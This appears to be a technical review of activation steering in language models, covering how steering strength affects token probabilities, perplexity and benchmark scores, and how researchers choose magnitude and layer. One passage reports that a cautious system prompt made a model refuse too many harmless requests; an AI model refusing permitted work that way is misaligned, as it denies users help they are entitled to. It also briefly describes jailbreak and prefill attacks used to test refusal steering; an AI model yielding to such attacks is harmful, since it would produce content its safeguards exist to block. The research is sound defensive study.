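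Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information. This fits the geometry. Rotating an activation from a right angle with the steering vector to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the part perpendicular to the vector to 71% of its original length. Adding the vector to reach the same cosine leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation 40% longer. In their comparison, addition gave much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy than rotation at large angles.

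Length is less of a concern when the same vector is added everywhere. Scaling each activation back to its original length after the addition changed the results very little. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserved length and reached the same average cosine, but it gave much higher perplexity at high strengths. The two methods distribute the change differently over tokens, which evidently mattered more than whether they preserved length. These comparisons all used one layer per model, three quarters of the way through, and Aparin and Gaintseva caution that the best balance between angle and length may differ at other layers.

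## What happens as the magnitude grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a theory of trade-offs like the one Aparin and Gaintseva measured between task scores and perplexity. They fix the direction, increase the coefficient α, and derive the effects on the probability of each token, on the target concept as a whole, and on the model's general ability to predict text.

### A model simple enough to solve

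The theory replaces the language model with a much simpler one, whose vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens. Each group is a concept. In one example, the groups are lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. A context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one group. The next token can come from any group, but every token is more probable after a context from its own group. Nothing else about the context affects the token's probability.

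The model stores one vector h for each context instead of passing the context through many layers, and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. It then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its data. The steering vector v is the difference between the mean stored vectors for positive and negative contexts.

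The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words. Another large simplification is treating the steered vector's effect on the logits as linear. In a real transformer, that effect passes through all the later layers, and even after the last layer the model normalises the residual stream before computing the logits.

### Which tokens gain and which lose

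Adding αv to h adds αWv to the logits. Because of the perfect training, each unsteered logit is the logarithm of the token's probability, plus a constant that is the same for every token and has no effect on the probabilities. Apart from such a constant, steering therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of token z, where

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over positive contexts c − average of log p(z | c) over negative contexts c

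M(z) measures how typical a token is of the positive examples. If a token is 7.4 times as probable after every positive context as after every negative one, its M is log 7.4, or about 2. In the simplified model, M is positive for all tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

Raising e to the power of the logits turns this addition into a multiplication, so the steered probability is

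p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / S(α)

where S(α) is the sum of p(z′) exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′. Steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because of the rescaling, a token can lose probability even when its own multiplier is growing. The rate of change is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × [M(z) − M̄(α)]

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains only while its M is above this average. The average itself keeps rising, because steering moves probability toward tokens with a high M.

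Suppose a model is about to write one of three tokens, and the target concept is joy. The token "the" has probability 0.90 and M = 0, "happy" has probability 0.09 and M = 1, and "ecstatic" has probability 0.01 and M = 2.

| α | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Average M | Either joy word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.261 |
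| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.574 |
| 2.25 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 | 1.00 | 0.661 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 | 0.867 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 1.81 | 0.975 |

The probability of "happy" rises from 0.09 to a peak of about 0.32 at α = 2.25, where the average M reaches 1. "Happy" then loses probability to "ecstatic" and falls to 0.14 at α = 4, even though it is a joy word and the model is being steered toward joy.

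Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M rise throughout and those with the lowest M fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak before any of the target tokens, in some cases at a negative α. So there is a range of α where the target tokens have become more likely but the probability has not yet concentrated on one or two of them.

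The position of the peak depends on the prompt. If the three probabilities start at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, as they might in a conversation that is already cheerful, "happy" peaks at α = 0.8 instead of 2.25. A coefficient that suits one prompt can therefore be too strong for another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues see this as a reason to adapt the coefficient to the input.

### The target concept, other concepts and overall prediction

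To follow a whole concept, let F be the total probability of its tokens. Adding up the rates of change gives

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (M_in − M_out)

where M_in is the average M of the tokens in the concept and M_out the average for all other tokens, both weighted by current probability. For the target concept, M_in is always positive and M_out never is, so F always rises. It rises slowly when F is near 0 or 1 and faster in between, which produces a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The last column of the table is an example. Individual joy words can lose probability while joy as a whole gains it.

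If a concept contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens, its total probability goes to zero as α becomes very large in either direction. The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the limit in the theorem and its proof is zero. If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its total probability falls over the whole range as α increases.

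Park and colleagues had predicted, from a similar model, that the probability of other concepts stays constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different assumptions and definitions. They add that experiments can miss changes in these probabilities, since researchers usually estimate a concept's probability by counting how often it appears in sampled text. If a concept's tokens hardly ever appear in the sample, a change in their probability goes unnoticed.

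The third result is about cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text. It is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × Var(M) × α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because perfect training has already brought the cross-entropy to its minimum, where the slope is zero. Small interventions therefore cost very little, and halving a small coefficient cuts the cost to a quarter.

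In the joy example, the variance is 0.118. At α = 0.1, the quadratic formula and the exact calculation both give an increase of 0.0006. At α = 1, the formula gives 0.06 and the exact calculation gives 0.09. At α = 4, they give 0.94 and 3.13. The formula is therefore inaccurate for strong steering.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. They prove this for predictions averaged over the training data, so steering toward joy could still improve predictions on text more cheerful than that data. It could also improve scores on a task, as moderate steering did for Aparin and Gaintseva.

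### Why extreme steering erases the prompt

In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps growing for as long as α does. A real transformer behaves differently because of normalisation. After steering, the residual stream at the last layer is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the stream at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of the updates from all later layers. Those layers compute their updates from normalised copies of the stream, whose size is limited however large α becomes, so R(α) is limited too. Only αv can grow without bound.

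The model normalises this sum before computing the logits, so only its direction matters. Suppose the length of h + R(α) never exceeds 100. Once αv has a length of 1,000, the sum points within 6 degrees of v, and the angle keeps shrinking as α grows. In the limit, the model computes the logits from the normalised v alone, so they no longer depend on the prompt.

If the researcher also adds the vector at each newly generated position, the model draws every token from the same distribution, regardless of what it has just written. Cross-entropy on a given text then stops rising, because increasing α further no longer changes that distribution.

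### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others were from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families. They steered toward 12 concepts, mostly traits such as joy, evil and lying, with a few topics such as mathematics. They used Gemma 3 12B to generate 500 positive texts for each concept. In the main experiments, the negative texts were 500 samples generated from an empty prompt by the model being steered.

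The single-token plots show the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. The probability of most of these tokens rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theory predicts. Most had peaked before α = 200, even though the selection favours tokens that do well under very strong steering. Many were plainly related to the target, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. The pattern also appeared with vectors built from only 10 positive and 10 negative texts.

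The match was weaker at layers further from the output. When early layers were steered, the tokens that peaked or took over were less often related to the concept. The tokens that took over were those with the highest M at the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers. The theory should fit best at the final layer, because the path from there to the logits is closest to the linear one it assumes.

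Cross-entropy matched the theory on all the models. On a million tokens of web text, it rose in a U shape as the coefficient α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large coefficients. Accuracy on MMLU fell as the coefficient on the "evil" vector grew.

The results for whole concepts were less regular. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each completion contained the concept. The curves were mostly sigmoid, but in the appendix the researchers describe the prediction as only partially verified, holding more often than not. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying and erratic at early layers, and the results were less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models.

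Some curves dipped before rising again. This was partly because a punctuation mark became the most probable token over a range of coefficients, so the model produced strings of dashes or full stops instead of words about the concept. Judging errors were another cause. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the early rise came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of related words that should not count, removed much of this false rise.

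### A trait score that rises and then falls

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found a different curve in a larger survey of behaviours. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, persona archetypes such as pirates, public figures, and styles such as double spacing. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 gave each response separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

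The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at large coefficients. A minority of behaviours, mainly formatting and style, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

The categories also differed in how high they peaked, but the paper's results conflict. In the tests of different coefficients, archetypes and styles peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. In the comparison with prompting, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and only 67.1 for archetypes. Public figures scored lowest in both. Steering scored 51.4 for them, compared with 89.1 for telling the model whom to imitate. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to impersonate someone like Marie Curie.

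The peaks are specific to this set-up. Bas and Novak steered with the raw mean difference, so a coefficient of 20 shifts activations by 20 times the distance between the class means, probably far more than ordinary text does. They also used one layer for every behaviour, and some behaviours might tolerate more steering at a different layer.

For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. They attribute this to reduced noise in the vector. But they also report that the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, so part of the apparent tolerance may come from shorter vectors.

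### How both curves can be right

The concept probability can keep rising while the trait score falls because the two judges measured different things. The judge in the steering-strength experiments had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so it would accept a response that repeated "ecstatic" a hundred times. Bas and Novak's judge used a separate rubric for each trait to rate how well a response exhibited it, and repeating one word portrays a joyful person poorly.

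The joy example shows how strong steering produces such text. At α = 4, joy words have a combined probability of 0.975, but "ecstatic" alone accounts for 0.837. The concept is almost certain to appear, but the model has little variety of words left to write a sentence with.

A rough calculation shows how a score can follow an inverted U as α grows even though the probability of a joy word keeps rising. Suppose a judge multiplies that probability by the text's readability, taken as the unsteered perplexity divided by the steered perplexity. The score is then 0.10 without steering and 0.24, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.04 at α = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

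This account also fits the exception for style. A model can keep using double spaces or dashes in text that no longer makes sense, so a judge can still detect the style.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes steering a model toward seven types of question, with one score for whether the output matched the intended type and another for fluency and format. The match score improved as the coefficient increased for all seven types, and its best value exceeded 0.9 for four of them, but fluency and format deteriorated at large coefficients. The vectors came from sparse autoencoders, so this is evidence about a related method more than a replication.

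### Early measurements of the damage

Researchers had fitted curves of this kind before there was a theory for them. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B models toward concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity. Strong steering produced gibberish, and they proposed a score that divides the change in a concept's probability by the relative increase in perplexity. From their observations, they assumed that the concept's probability follows tanh(α), which is a sigmoid, and that the logarithm of perplexity grows with α². Under these assumptions, the score rises and then falls as α grows, because the probability levels off while perplexity increases faster and faster.

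The later theory partly supports both assumptions. The target concept follows a tanh curve, but with a stretched α axis, and the quadratic holds only near zero. The comparison is approximate because von Rütte and colleagues steered 8 to 32 layers at once and rescaled each activation to its original length after every shift.

They also recorded how strongly they could steer while keeping perplexity below 10. In the best configurations for Llama 2 Chat, the largest coefficient was 4 for creativity and 6 for humour. For Mistral it ranged from 32 to 128, depending on the concept. Within the limit for humour, steering towards or away from the concept moved the probability of a humorous response between 0.26 and 0.84. For creativity the range was only 0.24 to 0.53, so perplexity could pass 10 before the responses were reliably creative.

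Perplexity on existing text doesn't measure how useful a steered chatbot is. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tested usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on topics such as coding, mathematics and role play, with GPT-4 as the judge. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward refusing harmful requests by adding a vector at layers 2 to 22. They then tried two kinds of attack: manual jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue it. The table gives the multiplier's size without its sign.

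| Multiplier | MT-Bench score | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 20.3% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 6.24 | 19.5% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 6.05 | 19.3% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 17.6% | 74% |

The first two increases in the multiplier together lowered the MT-Bench score by about half a point, and the third lowered it by 1.4 points. Most of the protection against prefilling also came with the third increase, so no multiplier in this range gave much protection without a large drop in the score. Stickland and colleagues compare losing a single point to halving the computing power used for a model's original training. Prompting preserved the score no better. A system prompt urging caution cut successful jailbreaks to 11.6% but lowered the score to 3.54, because the model refused too many harmless requests.

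They think steering does this damage because it produces activations that did not occur in the model's training. If so, training the model on such activations should reduce the damage. They fine-tuned it on ordinary questions while adding randomly chosen steering vectors, and penalised the KL divergence between its steered output and the original model's unsteered output. At a multiplier of 0.75, the retrained model scored 5.17 instead of 4.67, and the success rates for both attacks stayed the same. The improvement supports their explanation, but the retrained model still scored almost 1.5 points below its own unsteered score of 6.63.

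### What fluency scores miss

Incoherent text and wrong answers tend to occur together. In tests of feature steering on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports that responses with the lowest coherence rating were correct 30 to 35% of the time, and those with the highest rating 70 to 90%. But across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30 for both models. An acceptable coherence score is therefore weak evidence that the answers are still right, so researchers have reason to allow for lost capability as well as lost fluency.

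Cross-entropy sometimes rises as judged coherence falls. When Herbster and colleagues raised the fixed coefficient on Qwen3.6-27B, cross-entropy increased at the higher settings, in line with the disappearance of judged coherence. The two measures matched less well in Qwen2.5-7B. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, and that perplexity did not fully reflect this difference.

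The quadratic formula cannot account for such an asymmetry, because α² is the same for positive and negative coefficients, but the exact calculation for the joy example can. Cross-entropy increases by 0.53 at α = 2 but only by 0.13 at α = −2. Joy words were rare to begin with, so avoiding them adds little to the cross-entropy, while forcing them into contexts where they rarely belong adds much more. The asymmetry in Qwen's coherence may have a similar cause, but the imperfect match with perplexity suggests that it is not the only one.

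*Steering at the Source* also includes results on IFEval, a benchmark of how well a model follows instructions. The scores did not reflect the early stages of the breakdown, so a researcher who raised the coefficient until IFEval began to fall would already have set it too high.

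## How researchers set the magnitude

The magnitude affects both the behaviour and the damage, so researchers measure both when choosing it. They differ in what they count as damage and in whether they check the chosen value on new data.

### Searching above a coherence floor

The simplest procedure is to try a grid of coefficients, reject those that make the text incoherent, and keep the one with the highest trait score. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used it for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhyme or emojis. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with raw mean differences at layer 16 or 20.

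At each layer, the researchers tried the coefficients 1 to 5, and judge models scored the responses to five questions. Among the settings with an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one with the highest trait score. They then searched within 0.5 of that coefficient in steps of 0.1, stopping early if a setting reached a trait score of 90. Earlier work generally used a minimum coherence score of 50, which they considered too low to exclude repetitive text.

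This takes at most 100 responses per trait, five at each of up to 20 settings, but an average of five responses is noisy. If coherence scores have a standard deviation of 20 across responses, the average of five has a standard error of about 9. A setting with a true average of 70 would pass the floor of 75 more than a quarter of the time. This may be one reason some vectors, mostly on Qwen, still produced incoherent text at their best setting.

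When Subbiah and colleagues used the tuned settings for other tasks, such as summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, though tweet style became stronger. They scored these tasks with a different judge and scale, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference.

A coherence test on short text can miss damage that builds up over longer text. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) describe an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from its own output. They tried combinations of layer and coefficient for a vector between calm and stormy prose. A linear probe scored how stormy each short continuation was, and a judge model rated its coherence from 1 to 5. They needed both scores because the probe could rate meaningless text as very stormy.

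The researchers kept eight settings that passed the coherence filter. But when they steered with these settings in runs of 529 passages, each written from the preceding ones, a judge model classed 65% of the passages as degenerate, compared with 50% without steering. The faults included repeated words, drift from the story and the model returning to its role as an assistant.

### Bounding the range and setting a budget

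Researchers can narrow the search using the theory of steering strength. For small coefficients, cross-entropy rises with the square of α, so one measurement gives a rough estimate of the increase at other small values. If α = 1 raises cross-entropy by 0.01, a researcher who will accept an increase of 0.04 can try α = 2. The actual increase can be higher than the estimate, so the researcher still has to measure it at the chosen value, and should end the search before the text visibly breaks down.

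Researchers can limit in advance how much steering may degrade the model. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* to compare methods for making models less toxic. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxic output while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3% of its original value. Without such limits, a method could look better simply because it was applied at a higher strength. Within them, difference-of-means vectors lowered the toxicity score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 29.4% to 14.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 74.2% to 73.1%.

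The researchers chose these strengths using the same scores they report. The best of many noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck, so a new test could show more toxicity or more damage.

### Separate questions for tuning and testing

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tuned the coefficient on half of their 300 philosophy questions and tested it on the other half. They wanted to know whether vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" could reduce sycophancy as well as a vector built for that purpose. Each question stated the user's opinion and offered two answers, one of which agreed with that opinion. They measured sycophancy as the log-probability of the agreeing answer minus that of the other.

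Their vectors had length 1, so the coefficient was also the magnitude. They tried coefficients from −5,000 to 5,000 for Gemma 2 27B and from −500 to 500 for Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are shorter at the steered layer. They set these ranges by hand after seeing where each model's output degraded. In one side experiment, they kept Gemma's coefficient of 2,000 for a random vector in Qwen, and the model gave repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual prompts.

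For each vector, they chose the coefficient at which the sycophancy score differed most from the average for ten random vectors at the same coefficient. This discounts any change that a push of that size in a random direction would also cause. The table shows the test results for the purpose-built vector, which they subtracted to reduce sycophancy.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen coefficient | −2,000 | −200 |
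| Agreeing answers without steering | 59.7% | 84% |
| Change in sycophancy score | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change with random vectors (mean ± standard deviation) | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −1.10 ± 0.83 |

On Gemma, the vector's effect was about four standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors. On Qwen it was only one, and the average random vector had more than half the effect of the real one. Testing on new questions cannot reveal this problem, because a model that is sensitive to any added vector will be sensitive on those questions too. The role vectors had the same weakness on Qwen, where the three main ones averaged 98% of the purpose-built vector's effect.

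The split between tuning and test questions was also imperfect. Kelkar and colleagues repeated the tuning on several samples of questions, and in each test run 12 to 15% of the questions had appeared in the tuning set of another run. More seriously, their selection rule did not check coherence. For the "pacifist" role on Qwen, it selected a magnitude of 500, at which the model repeated "the truth that is the truth". They excluded that result, but a minimum coherence requirement would have prevented the choice.

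### Rescaling each vector to its steerable interval

To find the range of coefficients that they relabel as −1 to 1, Ogasawara and colleagues record an average score f, the logit difference between the answer that shows the trait and the other answer, at many coefficients on training questions. They then choose the interval from A to B, which must include zero, with the lowest value of

Loss(A, B) = ½(|min f − f(A)| + |max f − f(B)|) + γ(1 − [f(B) − f(A)] / (B − A))

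The first part is small when the scores at the ends of the interval match the lowest and highest scores found anywhere. The second part favors a steep rise in score between the ends, which excludes stretches where a larger coefficient barely raises the score. The researchers set γ, the weight on steepness, to 0.1, and found that values up to 0.3 gave nearly the same intervals.

Suppose the score is lowest at a coefficient of −1, where it is −2.0. It rises to −1.9 at a coefficient of −0.6, reaches its highest value of 2.0 at a coefficient of 0.5, and falls to 1.0 at a coefficient of 1.

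| Interval | Distance from the extreme scores | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| −1 to 0.5 | 0 | 2.67 | −0.17 |
| −0.6 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.55 | −0.20 |

The last interval is the best choice because it keeps nearly all of the effect and excludes the flat range below −0.6. Setting the strength to 1 then adds 0.5 times the raw vector.

The balance between the two parts depends on how the researcher scales the vector. Rescaling a vector from length 20 to length 1 makes every coefficient 20 times larger and every slope 20 times smaller, so γ = 0.1 would give steepness much less influence.

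Ogasawara and colleagues tested the rescaling on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions about social bias (BBQ), toxicity (ToxiGen) and truthfulness (TruthfulQA). The table shows the percentage of the time that the model preferred the intended answer.

| Condition | BBQ | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Addition, raw coefficient of 1 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
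| Addition, rescaled | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Coordinate setting | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |

A raw coefficient of 1 made the model worse on all three. Rescaling removed much of the harm, but addition still did no better than the unsteered model. Only coordinate setting improved on that baseline.

The loss function uses only answers to two-option questions, so it selects the magnitude that has the largest effect on those answers. The model's free text or general ability may deteriorate well below that magnitude.

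### The behaviour–capability frontier

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj combines a quality budget, held-out tests and random controls. Raj ran experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, covering seven behaviours (sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AIs).

For each behaviour, Raj built the vectors from one set of two-option questions and chose the layer on a second set, without considering the damage. At that layer, Raj tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). A coefficient α meets a budget ε if, for every benchmark k,

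L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A measured fall of less than 3 points is therefore not enough to meet a 3-point budget, because the interval must also rule out a larger one.

Raj chose the coefficient that moved the behaviour furthest in the intended direction among those that met the budget, or zero if none of them helped. This choice was fixed regardless of later results. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases for each budget. A nonzero coefficient passed if, on new questions, the confidence interval for its effect on behaviour was entirely above zero and all three benchmarks still met the budget.

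| Budget | Nonzero settings | Behaviour held up | Capabilities held up | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by almost the same amount on the validation questions (0.125) and the test questions (0.124). Under the 1-point budget, nearly all the failures came from the capability benchmarks.

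Sampling error probably explains part of that failure. Suppose a harmless vector changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends to about 1.1 points below zero, so the vector fails a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may account for some of the low survival rate. Choosing the strongest coefficient that meets a budget adds to the problem, because its measured accuracy loss is often close to the limit and can easily exceed it on a new sample of questions.

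Survival also depended on the model. Under the 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings survived and none of Llama 2's three did. Under the 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest survival rate (8 of 14) and Qwen had the highest (12 of 14).

### Comparing the settings with random vectors

Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, using 20 vectors of each kind. Norm-matched controls are random directions with the same length as the steering vector, and label-shuffled controls are the ones described earlier. For the KL-matched controls, Raj scaled random directions until they changed the next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. KL matching is useful because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts.

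The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls at about 96% of the settings for norm-matched controls, 84% for KL-matched ones and 73% for label-shuffled ones. These rates are more informative than the controls' average effects, which were close to zero for all three kinds. The averages alone are weak evidence because a random vector is about as likely to increase a behaviour as to reduce it, so the effects of 20 such vectors can cancel even if each is large.

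On Llama 3.1, the real vector passed the label-shuffled test at only 53% of the settings. Shuffled vectors still come from real differences between answers, such as their letters, which may make some of them quite effective. So for many settings on that model, the size of the effect alone does not show that the vector captured the intended behaviour.

### Damage that the budget did not cover

The budget limits losses only on the benchmarks it includes. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves step by step. Accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the budget. With only 64 questions, the result for any one setting is imprecise, and the confidence interval excluded zero for only 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and by more at higher relative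 strengths.

The three protected benchmarks are multiple choice. GSM8K requires a written solution, in which an error at any step can make the final answer wrong. This may explain why performance fell more there.

The effect on behaviour was also less reliable in free text. Raj gave the models 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model rated the responses from 0 to 4 without being told which ones came from a steered model.

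| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that steering changed as intended in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusal, but adding it did not increase it. Steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. The judge's ratings were not checked against human ratings, so small differences mean little.

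On Llama 3.1, 7 of the 24 responses with the refusal vector subtracted had not ended after 4,096 tokens, and neither had 5 of the 24 with the hallucination vector added. Raj excluded these prompts before the judging, so the table leaves out the worst text. A benchmark that scores only the model's choice of answer cannot detect this failure.

Multiple-choice results partly transferred to other multiple-choice questions. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases, and its confidence interval excluded zero in 9. Vectors with a clear effect on their own topic typically had a little under half that effect on the other. The hallucination vectors moved TruthfulQA answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases.

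### Letting the strength depend on the input

All of these procedures choose the same coefficient for every input, although a prompt that already shows the desired behaviour needs no steering. MERA (Hedström and colleagues, 2025) varies the shift by input, much like the adaptive shifts described earlier. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, it scales the shift with the distance to a classifier's boundary and sets a safety margin by cross-validation, which means repeatedly tuning and testing on different parts of the data.

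Their own method, Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), separates the decision about when to steer from the choice of vector. For additive steering, it changes the operation to

h ← h + g(h)αv, with g(h) = σ(w · h + c)

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate g(h) is a logistic probe's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from undesired text. With α = 2, a token that the probe rates at 0.9 gets an effective coefficient of 1.8, while one rated at 0.05 gets 0.1. A user can therefore raise α with less risk to ordinary text.

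The researchers trained one gate for each steered layer on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic. Before training, they reduced the activations to five principal components to keep the gate from separating so few sentences by chance.

The table gives the toxicity score, in per cent, under the budget described earlier of 5% for perplexity and 3% for MMLU.

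| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The gate reduced toxicity further in every comparison, with about the same amount of damage permitted. These scores again come from the data used to choose the strength, but the improvement is unlikely to be luck because it was consistent across three models and two kinds of vector.

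In a second experiment, researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content. They then gave it the opening of a fairy tale that had nothing to do with bananas. When steered with an ordinary difference-of-means vector, the model began to write about computer code. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the global strength.

DSAS needs a control set that represents the inputs that should not be steered, and a behaviour that a linear probe can recognise. If the probe cannot separate the two sets, its output stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the chosen coefficient, which is ordinary steering at a lower strength. The user still has to choose α. The gate is little use for a behaviour that is wanted in every response, such as a formal tone, because every input should then be steered.

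Wei and colleagues instead chose the strength after generating the text. For each new passage of the *Typhoon* text, the model wrote one candidate with each of the eight settings, and the researchers kept the candidate whose probe score was closest to the target storminess. The rank correlation between probe score and target was 0.96, compared with 0.80 when they chose a setting in advance. That comparison favours their method, because the same probe selected the passages and scored them. But the artist who had rated Conrad's original paragraphs also rated a sample of the generated passages without seeing the targets, and his ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the targets. The method requires eight generations for every passage used, and a judge model still classed 58% of the passages as degenerate.

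## At which depth steering works

Researchers usually choose the layer with a layer sweep, in which they steer at one layer at a time and compare the effects. For behaviours such as refusal and corrigibility, the best layers have mostly been between 35% and 70% of the way through the model, though it is less clear why.

### How a layer sweep works

To compare layers, researchers build a separate steering vector from the activations at each layer, add it at that layer, and measure the behaviour on new questions. Panickssery and colleagues did this at every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, with multipliers of −1 and 1.

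Raj's sweep in *How Far Can You Steer?* had two stages. The first computed the following difference for every layer ℓ:

B(+1, ℓ) − B(−1, ℓ)

B is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, at a coefficient of 1 or −1. In the second stage, Raj tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers around the best one. Raj then added each layer's greatest increase in the behaviour to its greatest decrease, and chose the layer with the largest total.

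The same coefficient can give different relative strengths at different layers, so a sweep across layers at a fixed coefficient can mix the effects of depth and strength. If a coefficient of 1 gives a relative strength of 0.20 at layer 10 but only 0.10 at layer 25, a smaller effect at layer 25 could come from the depth or from the lower relative strength. A fair comparison would use a coefficient of 2 at layer 25 to match the relative strength at layer 10.

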